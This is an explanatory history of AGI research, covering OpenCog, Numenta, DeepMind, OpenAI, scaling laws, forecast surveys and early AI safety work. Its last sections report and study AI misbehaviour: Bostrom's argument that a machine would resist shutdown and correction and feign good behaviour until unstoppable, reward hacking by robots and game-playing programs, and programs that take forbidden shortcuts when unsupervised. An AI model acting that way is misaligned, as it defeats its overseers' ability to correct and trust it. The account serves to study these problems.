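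OpenCog's programmers decided which parts a mind needs and how to connect them. The central part is the AtomSpace, a database that stores knowledge as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several items or even other links. "Ann lent Ben a bicycle" is a link between three items. "Carl doubts it" is a link between Carl and that first link. One program might use logic to infer that Ben now has the bicycle, while a second looks for patterns in who lends things to whom, and each can build on what the other adds to the database. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from this kind of interaction.

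*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new version of OpenCog, rewritten mostly from scratch on similar principles. The new version's first alpha release, an early test version, launched at the Web Summit in Lisbon in late 2025, Robotics and Automation News reported. It lets developers combine logic, evolutionary learning and deep neural networks, according to IT Brief UK. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), Goertzel called human-level AGI that year possible but not probable, and doubted that larger language models would achieve it. An alpha release after 17 years is poor evidence that designing a mind by hand works, but OpenCog had only about 15 to 30 people in 2020, so this isn't a decisive test of the approach.

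### Models of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, known for the Palm handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in California in 2005 with money from himself and other private investors. He believed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses much the same learning procedure throughout, so a program that copied this procedure could learn to see, hear or plan.

The first version of Numenta's program, hierarchical temporal memory, learned sequences and predicted what would come next. If traffic to a website usually rises at nine every morning but stays flat one day, the prediction fails and the program reports an anomaly. This was useful for monitoring computers but far from general intelligence. In 2018 Numenta published a broader theory, in which thousands of small columns in the cortex each learn models of whole objects and then vote on which object is being sensed. Someone who touches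 a kettle in the dark with three fingers recognises it sooner than with one, because few objects fit all three sensations.

Hawkins said he did not see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity", and Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Numenta as dismissive of safety. By 2020 Numenta had about 5 to 15 people working on AGI. In 2024 it launched the Thousand Brains Project, an open-source attempt to build learning machines based on the newer theory. The project has since become a separate nonprofit.

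Dileep George, another co-founder of Numenta, left to start Vicarious in San Francisco with Scott Phoenix in 2010, the year DeepMind began. Thiel's Founders Fund and Elon Musk invested in both DeepMind and Vicarious. Vicarious raised more than $100 million, and its legal form allowed it to put social benefit ahead of profit.

Vicarious built a vision program that represented an object's outline separately from its surface, as the visual cortex seems to. Once it had learned the outline of an A, the program could recognise the letter in stripes, in fur or half hidden behind a B. In 2013 the company announced that it could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors, and it published the method in *Science* in 2017. The program needed far fewer examples than a deep network, but recognising letters is a narrow task, and Vicarious turned increasingly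 to industrial robots. Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought the company in 2022, gave most of it to a robotics subsidiary and moved some of the researchers, including George, to DeepMind.

### Gradual learning

Marek Rosa, a Czech video-game developer, started GoodAI in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. Like Hassabis, he had wanted to build general intelligence since his teens and used games to pay for the attempt. GoodAI, in Prague, focused on gradual learning, in which a program learns easy skills first and combines them into harder ones. For instance, a program that can already find the third word in a sentence and spell a word backwards should need very few examples to learn to spell the third word backwards.

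Neural networks are bad at learning skills one after another, because training on a new skill changes the same weights that stored the old one and may erase it. GoodAI held a public competition on this problem in 2017 and worked on networks made of many small learners that teach one another, but this work did not produce a general learner.

GoodAI said its mission was to develop safe general AI "as fast as possible", but it also insisted that building AGI was not a race. Speed and safety can conflict, because safety work takes time. GoodAI had a dedicated safety team, which most of the surveyed projects apparently lacked. By 2024 it had come to rely on deep learning from much larger laboratories. It was adding long-term memory to large language models and making a video game whose characters ran on them.

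### Google Brain and Facebook AI Research

Google and Facebook paid for laboratories that had far more computers than any of these groups and mostly avoided the term AGI. Google started Google Brain in 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind. In 2012 the team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on still images from YouTube videos. One unit in the network came to respond to cats, although nobody had labelled which images contained them. In 2017 researchers from Brain and other parts of Google published the transformer, the network design that most later language models are based on.

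The 2020 survey nevertheless lists Google Brain only among the projects considered and rejected. The researchers noted that it had worked on AGI with DeepMind but judged that it focused on narrow AI. This was reasonable under their rules, but their list of 72 AGI projects therefore omits the group that contributed one of the most important steps towards general systems. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, under Hassabis.

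Facebook opened its laboratory, known as FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun wanted machines with human-level intelligence but objected to the term AGI, because he thought human intelligence was specialised. The survey includes FAIR only because of one project, CommAI, which set out to develop "general-purpose artificial agents". In CommAI's simulated environment, a teacher program sent the learner messages as streams of bits and rewarded correct replies, so the learner had to work out the language as well as the task. GoodAI used CommAI in its competition.

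CommAI faded, but PyTorch, FAIR's free software for training neural networks, became standard across the field. In 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, put FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, a bolder name than the one LeCun had objected to. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start his own company.

### What set DeepMind and OpenAI apart

Money explains part of the difference. GoodAI's $10 million would have covered about six weeks of DeepMind's losses in 2015. But the Human Brain Project had about $1 billion over ten years from 2013, as much as OpenAI's backers pledged, and most of it was public money. The project divided the work among more than a hundred institutions, was reorganised after heavy criticism, and ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. The money did not help much when so many institutions shared it and nobody knew whether the method could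 work.

Computing power cannot have been decisive by itself either, since Google Brain had at least as much of it as DeepMind. Microsoft also had computing power, and in 2017 it brought together more than 100 researchers in Microsoft Research AI, which could use the company's computers and aimed at "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence". Two years later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI explicitly to develop AGI, so it evidently did not think its own researchers and computers were enough.

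DeepMind and OpenAI also chose methods that worked, training neural networks instead of designing a mind by hand. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company that the deep-learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber co-founded in 2014, did the same. Several of its staff came from IDSIA, the institute where Legg had earned his doctorate, and it had a director of artificial general intelligence. But in 2020 it had only about 15 to 30 people working on AGI. Without a very rich backer, it had to find customers, and its business was using neural networks to inspect and control industrial processes.

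Talented recruits alone are not a sufficient explanation either. Google Brain had Geoffrey Hinton and FAIR had LeCun, two of the most respected researchers in deep learning, and Google and Facebook could match almost any salary.

DeepMind and OpenAI were unusual because they had all four advantages and leaders who made AGI the purpose of the whole organisation. It is hard to tell how much that purpose helped, because two successes are too few to separate its effect from that of the other advantages, and Google's researchers invented the transformer without it. It probably affected how the labs used their resources. A lab that existed to build AGI had a reason to put many people and computers behind one promising system, while researchers at a corporate laboratory could each follow their own interests. OpenAI used the transformer design for its first GPT language model in 2018, a year after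 Google published it.

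## What persuaded machine-learning researchers to take the goal seriously?

Between 2012 and 2020, neural networks learned to recognise photographs, play video games, beat the best Go players and write passable news articles. Each result convinced some researchers that general intelligence might be within reach. But most of these systems did only one task or had to be retrained for each new one. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, was the first to do many different tasks fairly well without retraining. Most researchers still changed their minds slowly, and in surveys the typical forecast for human-level AI hardly moved until 2023.

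### Image recognition

The earliest of these results came from a 2012 contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and made an error if the right one was not among them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports an error rate of 15.3 per cent for the network AlexNet, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet learned its 60 million weights from 1.2 million labelled photographs in five or six days, using two graphics cards of a kind that gamers bought for their home computers.

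The 2017 article reprints the original paper with a prologue about what the field had believed. According to Krizhevsky and his co-authors, most vision researchers thought that people had to design vision systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue is the winners' account, but their lead over second place was large enough to change minds on its own.

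AlexNet was a narrow system that could only label photographs, but its training method was more general, because nothing in it was specific to the objects being labelled. Experiments in the original paper also suggested that results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. This prediction mattered more to later laboratories than AlexNet's score did. If it was right, a laboratory with enough money could buy more computing power and data instead of waiting.

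Luck also played a part. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the argument that deep learning revived because hardware suited to parallel processing happened to be widely available. Another approach might have done as well if the games industry had paid for a different kind of chip. But deep learning now worked, and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, went on to co-found OpenAI and work on both its Dota 2 system and GPT-3.

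### Atari games

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled. DeepMind wanted a program that could learn from its own experience, and in December 2013 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described one that played seven video games from the Atari 2600 console. It received only the picture, the score, the list of possible actions and a signal when the game ended. It learned by repeating this loop:

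1. The program shrinks the last four frames to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feeds them to a neural network. It uses four frames because one still picture does not show which way a ball is moving.
2. For each possible joystick action, the network outputs an estimate of the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards.
3. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one. At first it always acts at random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to a tenth.
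4. It stores the frames, the action, the reward and the frames that followed in a memory that holds the last million steps.
5. It draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights to bring each old estimate closer to a target.

The target is

reward + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the action broke a brick for a reward of 1, and the best estimate for the next screen is 4. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the network's estimate was 4, training pushes it up a little. The estimates are worthless at the start, but the rewards are real, so accurate values spread backwards from the moment of scoring to the moves that led up to it.

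Drawing old steps at random is important because successive frames are nearly identical. A network that trained only on the latest frames could fall into a loop, for example by moving left, learning only about the left side of the screen, and so moving left again. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance dropped severely when DeepMind switched off the replay of old steps in a later version.

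The table gives average scores from the 2013 paper. The last column puts random play at 0 and the human expert at 100, a scale DeepMind used in its 2015 results.

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert | Program as % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
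| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

Mnih and his co-authors reported that the program beat all earlier methods on six of the games. The exception was Space Invaders, where a rival method that used a hand-made object detector had a higher best score. The researchers thought the program did badly on the last three games because they require long-term planning. The program also needed much more practice than the human expert, who had played each game for about two hours. It trained on 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at normal speed.

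In 2015 DeepMind published results in *Nature* for a program that played 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it beat earlier methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's level on more than half. In Breakout, the program learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. Kumaran and Hassabis called the work the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that went all the way from pixels to actions.

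This is true in one sense of "general" and false in another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish a system that people can train for any task from one that can already do many. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network each time, so the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. It also helped that all the games had a small screen, a few actions and a running score. Two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, remained difficult because points were so rare that a program acting at random almost never earned any. To make progress on them, Hosu and Rebedea had to start the training from positions that human players had reached, as described in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 games to 2020, seven years after the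 first paper.

### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo impressed people well beyond the specialists who had been impressed by the Atari results. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Hodson writes that 280 million people watched and that the win came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Researchers whose forecasts for Go were wrong by ten years had some reason to doubt their other forecasts. The inference is weak, though, because Go, like chess before it, may only have seemed a good measure of the distance to general intelligence.

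AlphaGo was first trained on the games of strong human players, but its successors were trained without them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a related Japanese game. The program, AlphaZero, started from random play, with no knowledge beyond the rules.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Before moving, the program simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and the search has explored little. If the network gives two moves 50 per cent each, but the program runs 600 of its 800 simulations on the first because the results there look better, training moves the network's probabilities towards 75 and 25 per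 cent. If v was 0.2 and the program goes on to win, training also raises v towards 1. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better moves to learn from. The program learns by self-play, in which a system's opponent is a copy of itself and so improves at the same rate.

Silver and his colleagues tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games. At chess it beat Stockfish, a champion program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. At shogi it won 90 games and lost eight against another champion, Elmo, and at Go it won 60 against a recent version of AlphaGo. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero was evidently much better at selecting which positions to examine. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, but the training used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games. One such processor would have needed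 more than two years to do the same work.

AlphaZero was a step forward from Deep Blue, whose engineers had built chess knowledge into it by hand. DeepMind used one algorithm and almost identical settings for all three games, but again trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero also needed the exact rules of each game to simulate the consequences of its moves. DeepMind removed that requirement in 2019 with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences. Neither program offered a way to learn a job that can't be practiced a million times, such as running a hospital.

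### Dota 2

OpenAI chose Dota 2, a messier game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base on a large map, most of which they cannot see. In a game of about 45 minutes, OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions, each time choosing from between 8,000 and 80,000 actions. A chess player makes a few dozen moves in a game and typically has about 35 options for each.

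*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained mostly by playing against itself, with a fifth of the games against its own older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, though 29 teams managed to beat it. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, it won 99.0 per cent.

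The program was less general than the Atari system in important respects. It could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters, ordinary code decided what equipment to buy, and OpenAI's staff wrote a detailed reward for things like collecting resources. It received the state of the game as lists of numbers, so it did not have to interpret the screen.

OpenAI Five was important because it used an existing learning method on a much larger scale. Compared with AlphaGo, the network was 20 times larger and trained for 25 times as long. The training took 770 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to 770 days on a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second. Many researchers had assumed that planning over tens of thousands of steps would require a new idea. OpenAI Five suggested that more compute could be enough, at least where a company could simulate the task cheaply. It also showed how poorly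 such systems adapted to change. When the game's publisher changed the rules, or the team changed the network, Berner and his colleagues had to convert the old network to fit and then continue training. They did this more than twenty times in ten months.

### Language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. No one has to label the text, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. People write about almost everything, so a model that predicts well has to learn some grammar, geography, arithmetic and much else.

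Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves as models grow. At OpenAI they trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. Their measure was the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives it 25 per cent, the loss is 1.39, and if it gives it 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. They found that with enough data, the loss depends on the number of weights N by a simple rule:

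loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 16 per cent. Similar rules held for data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a shallow, wide network came within 3 per cent of the loss of a deep, narrow one of similar size.

The rule let laboratories estimate how much a bigger model would improve before paying to train it, which the work on Go and Dota had not. OpenAI's leaders had been forecasting their need for hardware since 2017, and now they could base those forecasts on a curve. The curve also gives reason for pessimism, because under the rule for compute, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that Kaplan's team had recommended too little data for models of a given size, but the finding that loss falls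 smoothly with scale has held up.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the rule at a larger scale with GPT-3, which they described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest in Kaplan's experiments. For that increase in size, the rule predicts a loss about 30 per cent lower. They found that the trend continued with only small deviations.

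The lower loss mattered mainly because it made language models easier to use for new tasks. Researchers had previously adapted a model to each task by fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of examples of that task. GPT-3 needed only an instruction or a few examples in its input. If a user types several English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then one more English word, the model translates it. Its weights do not change, so the same model can do arithmetic in the next request.

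GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions on a trivia test correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. The last score matched that of the best models fine-tuned for the test that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and add three-digit numbers, but it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across 42 tests, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones, which suggested that the ability to pick up a task improved with scale.

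GPT-3 was a single trained network that could do many tasks, including some its makers had not prepared it for. Brown and his co-authors left open whether it learns a new task from the examples it is given or recognises one from its training. The difference matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, which is based on learning new skills, and much less under OpenAI's.

### What the field as a whole expected

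The researchers who built these systems were not typical of their field. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the first survey of the wider field. The median reply gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. But only 170 people replied, and more than 40 per cent of them had attended conferences on AGI, so the sample was partly made up of people who already took the goal seriously.

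Later surveys asked people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), took place in 2016. The research group AI Impacts repeated it with nearly identical questions for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table shows the years by which the combined answers gave each outcome a 50 per cent chance.

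| Year of survey | Replies | Machines outperform humans at every task | Machines could take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, the scaling laws and GPT-3 all appeared between the first two surveys, yet the forecast for outperforming humans moved by only one year, and the forecast for occupations moved to a later date. The forecasts changed much more between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, in November 2022. A product they could use themselves apparently persuaded most researchers more than papers did.

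Some of the shift may reflect who answered, because the 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues note that asking the same question in different ways can move the median by ten to 15 years, as much as the whole change from 2022 to 2023. But the wording stayed nearly the same between those surveys, so it cannot explain the change.

Researchers' own accounts of changing their minds are scarcer than one would expect, and the best known also dates from after ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, another of AlexNet's creators, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. If even Hinton held that view through AlphaGo and GPT-3, it is not surprising that answers to the surveys changed slowly.

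The field has still not converged on an early date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree this widely, so better information alone may not resolve the disagreement.

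### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in 2018 that deep learning found patterns without forming concepts. Some of his best evidence came from Vicarious, the company that had cracked CAPTCHAs. Its researchers tested a program that had learned to play Breakout by reinforcement learning. When they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, a change a person would hardly notice, the program's scores fell sharply. Marcus concluded that it had never learned what a paddle was, only which actions went with which arrangements of pixels. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols of older AI.

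In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found similar gaps in GPT-3. They gave it a passage in which someone mixed a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 generated a continuation in which the person was now dead. Later models handle such questions easily, using larger networks and more training rather than the separate symbolic machinery that Marcus thought necessary. This answers his examples, but his more general complaint still stands, because another success can't as easily answer the objection that nobody can predict where a network will fail.

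LeCun objected to relying on reinforcement learning. In 2016, when it was at its most fashionable, he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction, without labels, was the cake itself and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top. He argued that a reward is a single number, so a learner that depends on it needs an absurd number of trials, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours without having to go over a cliff first. GPT-3, which learned by prediction from unlabelled text, proved him right on this point.

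He was unconvinced because he thought text was the wrong thing to predict. In his view, an intelligent machine needs a model of the physical world that it can use to plan. He also argued that a system that writes one word at a time must become less reliable as its answer gets longer. If each word has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling an answer, and a mistake is permanent, an answer of 100 words has a 37 per cent chance of being right and one of 1,000 words has almost none. The arithmetic is correct, but mistakes are not always permanent. Current models can notice and correct them, and they complete programming tasks that run to thousands of words.

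LeCun's point about efficiency has held up better. The texts in Kaplan's experiments totaled 16 billion words, which would take a person about 120 years to read without sleeping, and GPT-3's training used far more. The leading models of 2026 still need vastly more language than a child hears. This inefficiency is a serious defect in a theory of intelligence, but it may not matter to a company that can afford the data.

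Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, thought the goal was a distraction. In 2015 he compared fear of evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The following year he proposed a rule of thumb that AI could soon automate any mental task a typical person could do with less than a second of thought. Language models have made the rule obsolete, since they now do work that takes skilled people hours. But Ng also believed that the benefits would come from applying known methods to particular problems, and DeepMind's own work provided good evidence for that. Its program AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and Hodson describes it as more accurate than its competitors in 2018. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

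Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a goal nobody has defined leads to bad science, because almost any impressive result can count as progress towards it and no result can count against it. Researchers then compete for high scores on standard tests, which bring attention and money even when the tests are a poor measure of real use. This argument doesn't depend on what machines will be able to do, so better machines cannot refute it. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

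The experiments of the 2010s partly answer the criticism that the goal was vague. DeepMind set out to beat Lee Sedol at Go, and OpenAI to beat Team OG at Dota 2. These were very specific goals, and both laboratories could have failed in public. The vague part was the later claim that a win at Go was a step towards a machine that could cure diseases. Tests of language models are harder to interpret than a match, because the training text may contain the answers. Brown and his colleagues found signs of this in GPT-3's results and marked or withheld the scores they trusted least. The problem had grown by 2026, when Sarma and colleagues reported evidence of such contamination across widely used tests. They add that models often reach the top of a leading test within two years of its release.

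## How did safety become part of the goal?

Before 2014 hardly anyone in machine learning studied how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Shane Legg had warned that it might kill everyone, and he and DeepMind's other founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. But most of the research came from the former Singularity Institute and a few philosophers at Oxford. By 2018 DeepMind and OpenAI both employed machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and some of them had jointly developed a training method that was later used for ChatGPT.

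These researchers set superintelligence aside and looked for faults in existing programs, such as simulated robots and Atari players, that resembled the ones philosophers feared in a machine much cleverer than its makers. They could test remedies on these programs, but this left open whether a remedy for a weak system would work on such a machine.

### Bostrom's argument

The argument reached a wide audience through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already published most of its ideas, but the book organized them and a university press published it. That August, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

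Bostrom begins with the idea, which I. J. Good also held, that a capable enough machine could help design still better ones, and that this might happen quickly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites his suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person, fast enough to do about 2,700 years of mental work in a day.

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine built to calculate digits of π would not decide that the task is pointless, because it would use its intelligence only to find ways of getting more digits. A machine's makers therefore have to give it the right goal, and a goal that sounds right may still be wrong. If they tell a machine to make people smile, the surest method might be to paralyse people's faces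 into smiles.

Even if the makers noticed such a mistake, the machine would have reason to stop them from correcting it. The π machine would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, and it could calculate more if it had more computers. So it has reason to protect itself, keep its goal and acquire resources, even without any fear of death or love of power. The same is true of a machine with almost any other goal. Bostrom adds that a clever enough machine would see the advantage of behaving well until its makers could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

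Critics disputed several parts of the argument. The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that machine intelligence would improve rapidly. He argued that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, and that each gain in intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last. Ernest Davis, who later wrote with Gary Marcus about GPT-3's mistakes, thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable goals. Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous, argued that an AGI need not pursue goals at all, because a collection of specialised tools could do the same work. Bostrom had already considered this in his book and worried that people would be tempted to give such tools more general abilities. Everitt and colleagues think competition between developers would increase the temptation, since a more general system can take over more work.

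Bostrom's conclusion still depended on the old question of whether developers could find their mistakes in weaker machines before building stronger ones. It holds only if machines improve too fast for that or hide their faults, and in 2014 nobody could test for either.

### Puerto Rico, the grants and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought Bostrom's circle together with leading AI researchers for a weekend in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three DeepMind founders on the scientific organising committee, alongside Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, his co-author on the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind investor, helped pay for the conference. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to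 repeat others' remarks without permission.

About 80 people appear in the group photograph. On Sunday morning, Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon, Bostrom and Musk spoke about whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The other main sessions covered jobs, and law and ethics. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, called the meeting a welcome sign that concern about AI risk was "going mainstream".

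The participants also produced an open letter, which thousands of people eventually signed. It called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and to ensure they do what people want. Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign this, so the signatures are poor evidence that the field accepted Bostrom's argument. Musk drew a stronger conclusion from them. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, as quoted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He gave the Institute $10 million for research grants.

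According to Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015), nearly 300 teams applied for the first round, and the Institute chose 37. They were to share about $7 million over three years. Several projects tried to make machines learn what people value by observing them. Others studied AI that explains its decisions, human control of weapons, or the economic effects of AI. The largest award, £1 million, went jointly to Bostrom's institute and a similar centre at Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

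Musk's donation covered about $6 million of that round. The remaining $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Open Philanthropy gave the money because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It was pleased with the results overall but found fewer very strong proposals than the Institute had led it to expect. Some good applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the grants were small for the effort involved. Deep learning was also under-represented, which was a serious gap because DeepMind was relying on it to reach AGI.

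Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who soon led safety work at OpenAI, helped Open Philanthropy read the applications. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The movement thus had some influence inside a leading laboratory as well as over academic grants.

The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre, called it a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Participants voted on draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported. Several went further than the 2015 letter. Under one, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and under another, superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. Hassabis, Legg and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever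 all signed. The principles were not enforceable, and it is hard to identify a decision that any laboratory made because of them.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Machine-learning researchers needed safety problems they could work on with existing programs, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed several. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

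Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended harm caused by a badly designed system. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become speculative and imprecise, and that researchers did not need it to discuss accidents. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
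| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | The goal leaves out things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The robot can score well without doing the job |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | People can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Some mistakes are too costly to learn from |
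| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaner in an office | The new place differs from the one it trained in |

The obvious remedies often fail. A designer could subtract points whenever the robot breaks a vase, but she would have to think of every other breakable thing too. If she penalised any change to the office, the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better rule would compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still isn't safe when the robot is halfway through lifting a heavy box.

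Reward hacking was already a familiar problem. In one experiment, a computer program meant to evolve an electronic circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby PC. Amodei and colleagues connected such cases with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

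The laboratories soon had examples of their own. In December 2016 Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark described a program that played a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

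DeepMind's researchers also worked on Bostrom's worry about correction. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute considered a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. If its owner keeps interrupting it whenever it rains, it may learn to stay indoors, because outdoor work seems to bring less reward. A robot that learns from interruptions might also learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some standard learning methods don't have this fault and that others need only a small change. Their proof covers a machine that learns by trial and error, but Bostrom had in mind one that understands what the off switch is for.

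In 2017 DeepMind published a set of small grid puzzles for testing eight safety problems. In one, a program loses points for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. Two capable learning programs took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. This was unsurprising, since nothing in their reward discouraged it then, but it gave researchers a small, repeatable example of a program that behaves well only when supervised.

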